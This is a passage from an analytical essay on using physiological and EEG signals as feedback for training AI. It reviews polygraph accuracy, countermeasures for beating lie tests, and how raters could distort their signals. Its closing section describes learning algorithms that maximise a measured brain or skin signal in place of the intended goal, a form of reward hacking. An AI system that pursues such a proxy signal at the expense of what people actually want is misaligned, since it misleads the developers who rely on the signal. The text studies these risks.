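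The comparison question test is the more widely used polygraph test. The examiner mixes relevant questions about the matter under investigation, such as whether the person robbed a particular bank, with comparison questions, such as whether the person has ever stolen anything from work. The comparison questions are meant to make everyone lie, or at least feel unsure. A guilty person is expected to worry more about the relevant questions, and an innocent person more about the comparison questions. If the relevant questions produce clearly stronger responses, the examiner concludes that the person is lying about them. The test therefore infers lying from relative arousal, and it depends on the assumption that innocent people worry more about the comparison questions.

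The concealed information test is designed to detect whether a person recognises details of a crime. The psychologist David Lykken devised it in 1959, partly to protect innocent people from false accusations. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows the answer should show an orienting response when they hear it. This response is the body's automatic reaction to something new or personally significant. Skin conductance rises, the pupils widen and the heart slows briefly.

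Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to react more to one option than to another, so the true option produces the strongest response one time in five. The chance of this happening on five questions in a row is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. This figure follows from the design of the test and requires no theory about how innocent people feel, but it does assume that the options are equally striking to an outsider. If the true option were slightly more striking than the others and drew the strongest response 40% of the time, the chance would rise to about 1 in 100.

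The concealed information test doesn't require the person to lie. In a simple version, someone picks a card from a deck, and the chosen card produces a distinctive response whether the person denies having picked it or claims to have picked every card. This makes the test the closer analogue of implicit feedback, where nobody has to say anything.

### Many causes for one response

The National Research Council found no bodily response specific to lying. A weapons scientist may react more strongly to a question about espionage than to one about petty theft because the espionage question is more alarming. People may also react strongly because they were once falsely accused or because they can tell that the examiner suspects them. A witness to a violent crime may react to the memory of it. Any of these reactions can make a truthful person look deceptive on a comparison question test.

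There is a logical problem here that better sensors won't remove. By Bayes' rule,

P(lying | response) = P(response | lying) × P(lying) / P(response)

An experimenter who tells people to lie and records their physiological responses estimates P(response | lying). A polygraph examiner needs P(lying | response), the probability that someone is lying given their response, which also depends on how often that response occurs for any reason. Confusing these two probabilities is known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy.

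The same rule applies to a decoder for disapproval. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's skin responds to 80% of the moments when a chatbot annoys them, 60% of the moments when it amuses them and 20% of all other moments. If 10% of the moments in a conversation are annoying and 5% are amusing, 29% of the responses occur at annoying moments. If 10% are still annoying but 50% are amusing, that share falls to 17%, even though the person and the sensor haven't changed. Police examiners can at least hope that the other causes of a response stay roughly the same from one suspect to the next, but training a chatbot changes what people read and therefore what they react to.

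Adding sensors has limited benefit. The polygraph's four measurements are only weakly correlated, and during some tasks heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions, so the four do not all measure a single quantity called arousal. Combining them reduces random error, but if fear of a false accusation affects all four, the combined result will still be wrong. The committee thought brain measurements had good theoretical potential, but pointed out that they rest on the same assumption that a person with something to hide will respond differently from a person without.

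Physiological responses also depend on the social setting. In experiments that resemble polygraph tests but involve no lying, members of stigmatised groups show stronger cardiovascular signs of threat. The evidence from polygraph tests themselves is thin and inconsistent. In one set of training examinations, false accusations were significantly more common among 81 truthful African American examinees than among 320 truthful white ones, though National Research Council staff could find no report on this set. Another set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference in accuracy. A rater who feels judged by the person running the session could also react to the setting, and the decoder would pick up those reactions along with reactions to the AI's answers.

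### What the 2003 review found

The committee judged 57 studies good enough to use in estimating accuracy, although it considered most of the research poor. For each study it calculated an accuracy index, A, which is the same measure as the AUC, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Type of study | Datasets | Tests | Median A | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, mostly mock crimes | 52 | 3,099 | 0.86 | Middle half from 0.81 to 0.91 |
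| Field, real investigations | 7 | 582 | 0.89 | All from 0.71 to nearly 1 |

These are respectable scores, in much the same range as those of Xu and colleagues' EEG decoders for simple games.

The percentage of correct verdicts depends on both A and where the examiner sets the threshold. If the threshold makes the test equally accurate for liars and truthful people, a test with A = 0.9 is right about 82% of the time, and one with A = 0.8 is right 72.5% of the time. By moving the threshold on the test with A = 0.8, an examiner could catch 88% of liars while falsely accusing half of the truthful people, or cut false alarms to 12% while missing half of the liars.

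Accuracy varied widely between studies. In those whose threshold produced about 10% false alarms, the tests caught between 43% and 100% of liars. The National Research Council found no explanation in the studies' size, quality, funding or date. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones, and if anything slightly less so. Concealed information tests had a higher median A than comparison question tests (0.88 from 13 datasets against 0.85 from 37), but the difference was not statistically significant.

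The committee concluded that in investigations of specific incidents, the polygraph can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when people have not learned countermeasures. It also believed that the published figures were too high, and compared them to early results for medical tests. Developers usually try a medical test first on people who are clearly ill and people who are clearly healthy. Accuracy then falls in ordinary clinics, where patients have milder cases, other illnesses and medicines that interfere. Volunteers in a mock crime are similarly clear-cut cases, because they know exactly what they did. But an employee who is asked about ever having disclosed classified information may not know whether a careless remark at home counts. Decoders that learn from a robot's obvious blunders have also started with clear-cut cases, so their accuracy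 may fall in the same way when the errors are less obvious.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In its best-known calculation, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with A = 0.90. It considered that level of accuracy higher than polygraph screening could really achieve.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
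|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. With the first threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail. Spies are five times as likely to fail, so a failure multiplies the odds by five, to about 1 to 200. With the second threshold, eight of the ten spies pass, and only 0.39% of loyal employees fail. Spies are then about 51 times as likely to fail, so a failure raises the odds to roughly 1 to 20.

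If 5,000 of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, failing the same test is fairly good evidence of guilt. The first threshold flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 (83%) are guilty, so a failure raises the odds of guilt from even to 5 to 1.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. With the second threshold, the test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without measuring anything would be correct 99.9% of the time.

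The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. In October 2006, the Department of Energy stopped using it to screen applicants and employees without specific cause (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). The council said that screening might still deter spies or draw out admissions, but only because people believe in the machine, and that an inert machine might work just as well. Similarly, if raters give better answers while wearing a headset, they may be taking more care because they think it can read their minds. Including a group that wears a disconnected headset would show whether that is so.

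The department's programme shows how a test can seem infallible. Of the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 reacted strongly enough to need further testing, and all 85 then admitted to some minor breach of security. Some officials counted these as 85 correct detections. But the committee had heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor breach, so questioning 85 randomly chosen employees might have produced nearly as many admissions. A developer could make the same mistake by reading only the chatbot answers that a decoder had flagged. Most long answers contain something to object to, so the flags would nearly always seem justified. A fairer check would be to read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers without knowing which were which.

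### How confessions can make a coin flip look accurate

Researchers who study the polygraph in the field need to know who was really guilty, and they often rely on confessions. But examiners obtain many confessions by interrogating people who fail the test. In 1991 the psychologist William Iacono published a thought experiment about how this can affect such studies. Charles Honts and Steven Thurber reproduced it to refute it in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019).

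Suppose police investigate 800 crimes, each with one guilty suspect and one innocent one, using a polygraph that is no better than a coin flip. They test the two suspects in random order and stop if the first one fails. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and nobody else does.

- In 400 cases the guilty suspect goes first. Half of them (200) fail, and 40 confess.
- In the other 400 the innocent suspect goes first. Half of them fail, so the police stop there and never learn the truth. The other 200 pass, so the police test the guilty suspect, 100 of whom fail, and 20 confess.

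The confessions confirm that 60 people who failed the test were guilty and that 20 people who had already passed it were innocent. A study of these confirmed cases would find 80 correct results and no errors, even though the test was worthless, because all of its mistakes are in unsolved cases.

Honts and Thurber object that these assumptions are unrealistic. They point out that confession rates can be much higher than 20%, and that in one military programme more than 90% of failed tests led to relevant admissions. But a higher confession rate doesn't change the argument. At 90%, the study would have 360 confirmed results instead of 80, and still no errors. Their objection that police usually test every suspect is more important. If both suspects always take the test and the confession rate is still 20%, 400 guilty people fail and 80 of them confess. Of their 80 innocent partners, 40 have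 passed and 40 have failed. The coin flip then scores 75% instead of 100%, which is still well above its true accuracy of 50%, and all of its visible errors are on innocent people.

Honts and Thurber have better evidence on whether real polygraphs are as bad as this. A field study that Honts published in 1996 found no difference in accuracy between cases confirmed by a confession and cases confirmed in other ways. They also cite a review of 215 exonerations in which polygraphs had played some part. Before trial, 44 of these innocent people had passed a test and 23 had failed. A coin flip should have produced about equal numbers. But the tests still failed one innocent person in three, and lawyers are probably more likely to put a pass on record than a failure. Laboratory studies avoid the confession problem because the experimenter decides who is guilty, and they also find accuracy well above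 chance. Polygraphs therefore do better than a coin flip, but Iacono's argument is still a good reason to distrust field studies, because selecting cases by confession would make a mediocre test look very good.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, combined 138 datasets, 43% of which appeared too late for the 2003 review. Their overall result corresponds to an AUC of 0.91, even though they counted inconclusive tests against the polygraph. They included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard, so that they could test whether the type of study made a difference. The correlation between test results and the truth was higher in field studies (0.76, or an AUC of roughly 0.95) than in experiments (0.64, or roughly 0.88).

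Honts and colleagues link this difference to motivation, since people with more at stake should react more strongly. But Iacono's selection effect would also make field studies look better, and the meta-analysis can't separate the two explanations because the datasets with real consequences were the field datasets. Among the experiments, those that offered an incentive scored only slightly higher than those that offered none (0.66 against 0.61), and the difference was not significant, which counts somewhat against the motivation explanation. In 2019, Honts and Thurber had argued against Iacono on the grounds that field and laboratory results did not differ dramatically.

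Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research since 2003 and concluded that its quality had hardly improved, that the comparison question test's error rate remains unknown and that the National Research Council's main conclusions still stand. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, had already argued that the test is biased against innocent people. A newer review, *Lie Detection*, is less critical. It finds that physiological methods detect lies better than people can by watching behaviour, but fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

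This disagreement makes little difference for screening. The 2021 meta-analysis estimates that the test catches 88% of liars and clears 84% of truthful people. At those rates, testing the 10,000 employees would catch about 9 spies and flag about 1,570 loyal employees, almost the same as in the committee's first row.

The dispute matters for implicit feedback mainly because it shows how the choice of test cases can inflate accuracy. In one study of a screening polygraph, examiners learned at once when they had wrongly flagged a truthful person, and they questioned that person further. The researchers dropped some of these people when an innocent explanation turned up, but nobody looked for similar reasons to drop the correct detections. The study's A was 0.90. EEG researchers routinely discard recordings spoiled by blinks or movement, which is sensible if they decide what to discard before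 seeing the decoder's output. If they look harder for a blink whenever the decoder is wrong, its measured accuracy will rise in the same way.

### What changes when the signal trains a machine

A person rating chatbot answers is not under suspicion, which removes some of the polygraph's worst problems. Raters have no false accusation to fear, and most have no reason to hide their reactions. The signal also doesn't have to classify each person correctly, because training averages many responses and nobody's job depends on any single one.

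Random decoder errors only increase the number of responses needed for such a comparison, so being clearly better than chance can be enough. A test that is useless for finding spies can therefore be quite good at comparing two versions of a chatbot. If one version gives a bad answer 20% of the time and the other 30%, a decoder at the committee's first threshold (80% hits and 16% false alarms) would flag 28.8% of the first version's answers and 35.2% of the second's. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 420 responses to each version, compared with about 150 if the labels were perfect.

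The lesson of the ten spies does apply to rare faults. Suppose the two versions produce something seriously harmful in 1 and 2 out of every 1,000 answers. The decoder would flag 16.06% of one version's answers and 16.13% of the other's. Detecting that difference would take about 2.6 million responses to each version, compared with about 12,000 perfect labels. Even a tiny difference in false alarms, caused for example by one version being slightly funnier, would hide it. A bodily signal could therefore be useful for common annoyances but nearly useless for the rare failures that safety researchers worry about most, unless those failures produce a much more distinctive response.

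Another problem that carries over to AI training is that the signal may add little to other evidence. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence that the polygraph improves on what investigators could learn by other methods. Honts and colleagues found that it adds information over almost the whole range of possible guilt rates, but they compared it with people's unaided judgement of who is lying, which is right only about 54% of the time. In AI training, a physiological signal has to improve on ratings, which are a much stronger baseline.

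### A question with its own controls

The concealed information test has a better scientific reputation than the comparison question test, mainly because the false options act as controls. A 2014 meta-analysis by Ewout Meijer and colleagues compared how well different signals separate people who have the hidden knowledge from people who don't. The average difference between the two groups was about 1.6 standard deviations for skin conductance, 1.1 for breathing, 0.9 for heart rate and 1.9 for the P3, the EEG peak that Zhuang and colleagues used to train a simulated car. If the scores follow bell curves, these differences correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.86, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.91.

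Police seldom use the concealed information test outside Japan. The examiner has to know details of the crime that only a guilty person would recognise and that the news has not reported. Honts and colleagues, who favour the comparison question test, add that nobody knows which details criminals remember, and that the concealed information test misses many guilty people in the field. Even in Japan, examiners give about 5,000 tests a year, which they put at 0.6% of criminal cases. An innocent suspect may also react because of a chance association. If the murder weapon was a revolver, for example, someone who owns an unregistered pistol may react to any mention of a handgun.

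Most of these difficulties disappear when a researcher uses the same design to calibrate a feedback decoder, because the researcher writes the material and knows where the errors are. The researcher could show a reader sets of five sentences on a familiar subject, matched for length and vividness, with one false sentence in each set. If the decoder detects errors, the false sentence should produce the strongest response. The researcher could also make one of the true sentences surprising. If the decoder picked out that sentence as often as the false one, it would be detecting surprise rather than error.

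Comparing sentences within a set cancels out much of what makes bodily signals hard to interpret, because a hot room, a badly placed electrode or a naturally sweaty hand affects the responses to all five sentences about equally. The developer can also check whether the decoder works for a particular person without needing anyone else's recordings. By chance, the decoder would rank the false sentence first in about 4 of 20 sets, and would do so in 9 or more only about 1% of the time. If someone scores 5 out of 20, the decoder may be unable to read that person's reactions, and the developer would find this out before using the data.

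These controls rule out only the causes the researcher thought to match. For example, false sentences might take longer to read, and the decoder might respond to the extra effort. Giving readers different versions, so that each sentence is true for some and false for others, would control for differences in wording but not for the effort of reading something false.

The design also works best where the researcher knows the right answer in advance, as with facts, sums and broken instructions. The researcher has no such answer for whether a joke is funny or advice is kind. To build a matched set for those questions, the researcher would first have to ask the readers what they think, so the calibration would depend on the same ratings the signal was supposed to improve on.

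## People who change their own signals

Matched sentences can show whether a decoder works on a cooperative reader, but some readers may want it to fail. In 2004, undergraduates at Northwestern University used a simple trick to beat a concealed information test based on brain signals. David Lykken, who devised the original test, had thought in 1998 that a brain-signal version would be hard to beat, because the signals arrive within a few hundred milliseconds and nobody had yet shown that people could alter them at will. Supporters of bodily feedback for AI now make much the same argument.

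### Adding a response instead of hiding one

Examiners in a lie test look at how much a person's average response to the incriminating items exceeds their average response to the comparison items. A person who can't stop the first from rising can still cancel the difference by raising the second. Calming down works much less well, because halving every response halves the difference without changing its sign. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) point out in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* that someone who dampens or raises every response can at best get an inconclusive result.

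This may be why drugs have had so little effect. In a 1981 experiment, a tranquilliser made concealed knowledge harder to detect, but the National Research Council lists later experiments in which the same drug and similar ones made no significant difference. The countermeasures that work usually add a response. Physical ones use small hidden movements or mild pain, and mental ones use arithmetic or an exciting memory.

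Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) tested both types in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*. An examiner using field techniques questioned 120 members of the public, 100 of whom had committed a mock crime. The researchers had trained 80 of those 100 in either a physical or a mental countermeasure. About half of each trained group beat the test. The countermeasures affected the cardiovascular measures most and were hard for instruments or observers to detect. In their 2001 paper, Honts and colleagues likewise summarise their earlier experiments, including one from 1985 on physical countermeasures, as showing that expert training lets about half of guilty people pass.

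Training in countermeasures doesn't always work. In *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception*, Honts (1982) tested 48 students, trained two of the three guilty groups and found no change in the verdicts. But the examiner called 42% of the tests inconclusive, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The National Research Council pointed out that most of the evidence for countermeasures came from Honts and his collaborators, and all of it from mock crimes with little at stake. It knew of no open research on people with strong motives and long training, who might do better or worse than the people in these experiments.

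Some sensors are harder to fool than others. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, an experiment with 40 people, found that a physical countermeasure lowered accuracy and a mental one lowered it less. According to the review *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, mental countermeasures made skin conductance less informative but had no visible effect on a measure of breathing. A decoder that combines several signals might therefore resist some tricks, as long as it doesn't rely mainly on the signal that people can change.

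### Brain signals

The Northwestern experiments are the most relevant to AI feedback because they used EEG. In *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004) divided 33 students into three groups of 11. Two groups committed a mock theft, and the third was innocent. Everyone watched words appear on a screen, one every three seconds. A sixth of the words were details of the theft, another sixth were targets that required pressing a different button, and the rest were neutral. Rare and meaningful items produce a large P3, so the details of the theft should produce one in the students who committed it.

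One group of thieves learned to give the neutral words a secret meaning by linking each category of word to a different hidden act. In a second experiment, students from an advanced laboratory class concealed their birth dates in three weekly sessions. They knew of no countermeasure in the first week, used one in the second and stopped using it in the third. The table shows how many people each scoring method identified as hiding something.

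| Group or session | Size of the P3 | Shape of the EEG response | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, no countermeasure | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Theft, countermeasure | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Innocent | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Birth date, week 1 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Birth date, week 2 (countermeasure) | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Birth date, week 3 (none) | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

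The groups are small, but the fall from nine detections to two is unlikely to be chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.08, probably a misprint, since those counts give about 0.009. The evidence from the second experiment is weaker. In the first experiment, the trick had no visible effect on the shape comparison, which missed nearly half of the thieves anyway.

In the second experiment, the countermeasure lowered the P3 to the birth date and raised the responses to neutral items only slightly. A birth date stands out less when several of the other dates also mean something. People had lowered an involuntary brain response by changing what the items meant to them, without having to suppress it.

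In the third week, reaction times returned to normal, which suggests that people had stopped using the countermeasure, but the P3 to the birth date stayed small. The test caught seven of the twelve, and the other five looked just like innocent people. In a comparison group that never learned the trick, the test caught nine of ten that week. The difference between seven of twelve and nine of ten could easily be chance, but the lasting drop in the P3 was statistically clear, and the comparison group showed no significant drop. One practice session may therefore change a person's signal for at least a week, even after they stop trying to change it.

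Brain scanners have the same problem. In a study published in 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues trained people to use hidden countermeasures against an fMRI version of the test. Accuracy for individual participants, based on activity in the prefrontal cortex, was 100% when they cooperated and 33% when they used the countermeasures. Neuroscience News' *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques* covers a later experiment on purely mental countermeasures, which involve only a shift of attention and produce no visible movement.

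Some people can also suppress a response directly. In 2013, Zara Bergström and colleagues reported that people who tried not to remember a mock crime showed weaker memory-related EEG responses to reminders of it, which let guilty people escape detection. So even assuming that people can only add responses overestimates how well the test resists manipulation.

### What people manage without training

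Most raters would have no expert to coach them, and untrained people do badly against the polygraph. In the 2001 experiment by Honts and colleagues, half of the 192 participants stole an envelope containing a dollar. About 90% of the thieves later said they had tried to influence the test, but their attempts had no measurable effect on their scores. *Spontaneous countermeasures during polygraph examinations* (Otter-Henderson and Honts, 2001) also found no measurable effect among 40 people who lied on a job application, 31 of whom tried countermeasures. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) pooled data on 65 people from four experiments. Most of the guilty people tried a countermeasure, and none of those who tried one passed.

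Reading about the polygraph doesn't seem to be much help in beating it either. In *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, some participants had a week with a book that explained the polygraph and possible countermeasures, and the test worked as well on them as on the other participants.

Untrained people may fail mainly because they choose the wrong kind of countermeasure. In the 1988 study, they mostly tried to relax or control their breathing, which is a way of damping all their responses. The thieves in the 2001 experiment mostly reported mental tricks, such as telling themselves that the theft was only part of a study, and few tried anything physical. They also had only one attempt, had little to gain (the bonus for passing was one dollar) and could not see their own recordings. A rater might have thousands of attempts and a strong reason to learn.

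Honest people try to influence the test as well. In the same experiment, 46% of the innocent participants tried something to look more innocent. Negative scores point towards guilt, and theirs averaged −3.91, against +4.55 for innocent people who tried nothing. This difference doesn't show that the attempts backfired, because participants chose whether to try countermeasures, and those who felt their hearts pounding may have been the most likely to do so. Otter-Henderson and Honts found no such effect among the 12 truthful people in their study who tried something. A sincere rater who worries that a headset might reveal a prejudice could also try to influence the recording, which would then reflect the worry as well as the AI's answer.

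### Catching people who try

In the 2001 experiment, three government instructors rated how likely each person was to have used a countermeasure. Their ratings had almost no correlation with what people reported doing, although polygraph examiners often say they can spot countermeasures. Of the instructors' 44 positive judgements, 21 were about innocent people. Motion sensors can reveal some physical countermeasures, but the National Research Council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones.

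Reaction times are more promising for detecting countermeasures. In the second week of the Northwestern birth-date experiment, everyone took longer to respond to neutral dates than anyone had in the first week, because they had to remember which hidden act went with which date. But in the mock-theft experiment, the times of people with and without the countermeasure overlapped, and the three fastest users all escaped detection. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention a follow-up in which students found it easy to slow down on every item, which removed the telltale difference.

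The same laboratory then redesigned the test. In the older version, people had to recognise each item and decide at the same time whether it was a target. The new version, called the complex trial protocol, separates the two tasks. A person first presses a button to acknowledge an item, whatever it is, and a moment later decides whether a different item is a target. When people used countermeasures on all the neutral items, the response to the incriminating item grew instead of shrinking. In the first two experiments, the test caught more than 90% of people with concealed knowledge, with false alarm rates between 0% and 8%, and slow responses to the first item revealed attempts at cheating.

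Labkovsky and Rosenfeld (2012) described the Complex Trial Protocol as the only physiological deception test reported at the time to resist countermeasures. They developed the test themselves, and they considered every other published design still vulnerable. Like other concealed information tests, the protocol could show a company whether a rater recognises something, but not whether the rater likes an answer.

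Overdoing a countermeasure can also leave a statistical trace. Suppose a reader works through 20 sets of five matched sentences, each set containing one false sentence, and always adds a response to a true one so that the false one never ranks first in response strength. For someone who couldn't tell the sentences apart, the chance of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A careful cheat would let the false sentence rank first now and then, but most people wouldn't bother to plan that much.

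### Slower changes

A person can also learn to change a signal over days or weeks. Neurofeedback shows people a live measure of their own brain activity so that they can practise raising or lowering it. Neurofeedback research was well under way by the 1980s. In 1999, German researchers reported that two almost completely paralysed patients had learned to spell words by controlling slow shifts in their EEG. The patients needed months of practice, and people differ a lot in how well they learn.

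People can learn to change their own signals without knowing what they are controlling. In a 2011 experiment by Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues, a disc on a screen grew when activity in a participant's visual cortex resembled the brain's response to a particular pattern of stripes. Participants knew only that they should make the disc bigger. They succeeded over several days, and afterwards they were better at seeing that pattern.

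An AI that visibly adapts to its rater could have the same effect as the disc. If a chatbot becomes briefer whenever the decoder detects what it classifies as annoyance, a user who likes brief answers gets a small reward for producing that signal. The user wouldn't need to understand the EEG or intend to cheat. Paying raters for "clear" signals would create a similar loop, especially if they could see a quality score after each session.

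A study from the University of Texas at Austin, published in *Advanced Science* in July 2026, comes closest to testing this with error signals. Deland Liu and colleagues had people steer a cursor while software sometimes rotated its path. According to the press release, WebWire's *Can brain-computer interface training improve your ability to catch mistakes?*, everyone trained daily for five days. After each trial, one group said whether the path had been rotated, then learned whether they were right. The other group saw whether the decoder had found an ErrP in their EEG.

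Ordinary training improved people's perception of large rotations but not of small ones. People given brain feedback learned faster and improved at perceiving small rotations too. The Pe, the positive part of the ErrP, grew over the five days as perception improved. The press release doesn't include the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference between the groups is.

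The release describes this as learning to modulate brain activity, which is different from faking a signal. The larger signal went with better perception, so it was arguably a more accurate indicator of errors than before. To show that people can fake an ErrP, researchers would have to ask them to produce one when the cursor moved correctly, or to withhold one when they saw it go wrong. The Texas result shows that a person's ErrP can change. A rater who becomes more sensitive to small errors would set off the decoder more often, so a robot that hadn't changed would seem to be getting worse.

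### Can people produce an ErrP at will?

Direct evidence on whether people can change their own signals is hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests they have at least some control. Psychologists have often found that people respond more strongly to their own mistakes when accuracy matters more to them, for example when mistakes cost money. A rater who stops caring about the task may therefore produce a weaker signal, and one who looks away from the screen will produce none.

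People may be able to raise the signal without controlling their brain activity, by changing what they want to happen, because an ErrP depends on what the observer wants. In the Bremen experiment with the real robot arm, only the participants knew which movement was correct. A participant who secretly decided that "left" should mean "right" would presumably have produced genuine error signals whenever the robot moved left, and the robot would have learned the reversed rule.

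The same might work with a chatbot. Someone who treats every mention of a rival's product as a mistake could come to react to such mentions much as other people react to real mistakes. The Northwestern students did something similar when they gave neutral words a secret meaning, although they changed the P3 and not the ErrP. If the chatbot version works, the signal could be involuntary and still offer little protection, because the person has chosen the standard it reflects. Researchers could easily test for this effect by giving half of the observers a private rule about what counts as an error and checking whether the decoder's output matches that rule or the assigned task.

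### What paid raters might want

Paid raters would have different reasons to distort their signals, probably most often to save time. A rater paid by the item can click through ordinary comparisons without reading them. A headset that detects inattention makes this less useful. If the headset detects only errors, a rater who stops paying attention in effect approves everything, because the Bremen robot and others like it count the absence of an ErrP as success.

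This kind of laziness does the most harm when it is uneven. Suppose a decoder catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of good passages when a rater reads carefully, but the rater skims half of every long answer. An error then raises the chance of an alarm by 70 percentage points in a short answer, but by only 35 points on average in a long one. Training would penalize errors half as much in long answers, even though nobody had tried to deceive the system.

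Raters also have a financial reason to produce strong signals. A company might sensibly drop raters whose reactions its decoder can't read, so those who want to keep their income would want to react strongly to any errors the company planted as tests. Exaggerated reactions to obvious errors would make a rater look excellent during calibration but reveal little about how well the decoder works on subtle errors.

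Raters with a cause have the most reason to learn a real countermeasure. They might want a chatbot to favour a political party, a religion or an employer's product. They would also be the hardest to catch, because they could respond honestly to almost everything, including every planted error, and distort their signals only for the few answers that concern their cause.

Raters might not need to fake anything, because blinking can be enough to get a recording discarded. Rosenfeld and colleagues dropped four people from their first experiment for blinking too much. A rater who dislikes 30 out of 100 answers in a certain style, but wants that style to succeed, could blink to spoil 15 of those 30 recordings. The company would then see 15 bad reactions in 85 usable recordings, or 18% instead of 30%. Most people can blink on purpose, so this takes much less skill than controlling an ErrP.

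### Lying with a button and lying with a body

Dishonest ratings take no skill, and a group of raters needs only to agree on what to click. If 5% of raters always choose answers that mention a certain product over answers that don't, and the rest have no preference, the answers that mention it win 52.5% of comparisons. In the usual reward model, that corresponds to a gap of 0.1 between the scores. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, training would make those answers about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

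Using bodily signals would stop many of these people. A group would have to find a countermeasure that works on the particular decoder, teach it to everyone and keep it up for many hours. If trained raters did about as well as people trained to beat the polygraph, perhaps half would succeed. This difficulty gives bodily signals an advantage over ratings, particularly against casual dishonesty, which is probably more common than organised campaigns.

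However, people who do succeed in changing their signals could have more influence than they would with a button. A click counts the same whether or not it is sincere, but a decoder misses many sincere reactions and may detect deliberate signals much more reliably. If its balanced accuracy were 70% for sincere reactions and 95% for deliberate signals, the earlier formula, 2b − 1, would give a sincere rater a weight of 0.4 and a faker a weight of 0.9.

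If the two groups want opposite things, the fakers win when their share of the raters exceeds the figure in the table. The last column assumes that half of the fakers fail to learn the countermeasure and have no influence.

| Feedback | Share needed if everyone in the group succeeds | Share needed if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Button clicks | 50% | n/a |
| Decoder that reads sincere reactions with 70% accuracy | 31% | 47% |
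| Decoder that reads sincere reactions with 60% accuracy | 18% | 31% |

The 95% is an assumption, and nobody has shown that people can produce ErrPs that reliably. A clenched jaw or a deliberate eye movement could be detected that reliably if the decoder misclassified it as a brain response, but good filtering should largely prevent this. The calculation still shows that a signal can be hard to fake and yet less secure than a rating. When a decoder often misclassifies honest people's responses, anyone who learns to produce a clear signal gains extra influence.

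## Systems that learn to trigger the measured signal

A learning algorithm can find a way to fool a decoder by trial and error, whereas a person has to learn a trick and keep it up. Researchers have already used this kind of search to find pictures and sentences that raise or lower a brain signal, and in one experiment the search took less than ten minutes.

### A checkerboard turned up to full contrast

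The clearest case is the checkerboard experiment by Gallitto's team in Essen. Ten people each did two runs in an fMRI scanner, watching a flickering checkerboard for five seconds at a time with eleven seconds of rest in between. A learning algorithm chose the contrast and the flicker frequency. After each showing, software estimated how strongly the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, had responded. That estimate was the algorithm's only reward. The algorithm kept a table of how well each combination had done and used it to pick the next one.

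After 35 showings, which take a little over nine minutes, the preferred contrast in all 20 runs was 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the top setting in the results. Even if every run had to end at either the top or the bottom of the scale, with equal odds, all 20 would end at the top by chance only about once in a million tries. The team used the first three people's runs to adjust the algorithm by hand, but without those three the chance is still only about 1 in 16,000.

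The algorithm did much worse with the flicker. It settled on the lowest frequency in 8 runs, the highest in 11 and a middle one in the last, and for six of the ten people the second run gave a different result from the first. The team reports a preference for 18 cycles a second, plus or minus 10, which is probably just an average of opposite extremes. Averaging each person's two runs gives a mean of 0.52 on the 0-to-1 scale and a standard deviation of 0.30, almost the same ratio as 18 to 10. A search guided by a noisy signal can therefore find the right setting for a strong influence but an arbitrary one for a weak influence, and the final settings look equally definite in both cases.

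The team's goal was high activity in the visual cortex, so the algorithm did what they wanted. But suppose a company used the same activity to measure interest. Paying attention to a picture raises activity in the visual cortex, so among ordinary photographs the interesting ones might well produce more of it, and the measure could agree with people's ratings in a calibration session. Contrast drives this activity much more directly, though, so the algorithm would end up at a glaring checkerboard. The company's charts would show peak interest while the person in the scanner was bored or had a headache.

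Nothing would have malfunctioned, since the activity really would be high and a perfect sensor would give the same reward. Flattery earns a good score by producing pleasure, but here the feeling would be absent. The measure matched the ratings when the company checked it only because nothing was adjusting the contrast at the time.

### Skin conductance in place of fear

*Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2024) describes an experiment in which an image generator made pictures of animals for 20 people. Each round had eight pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm combined features of the highest-scoring ones to make the next eight. One version scored the pictures by people's fear ratings, a second used the strength of their skin response instead, and a third, the control, assigned random scores.

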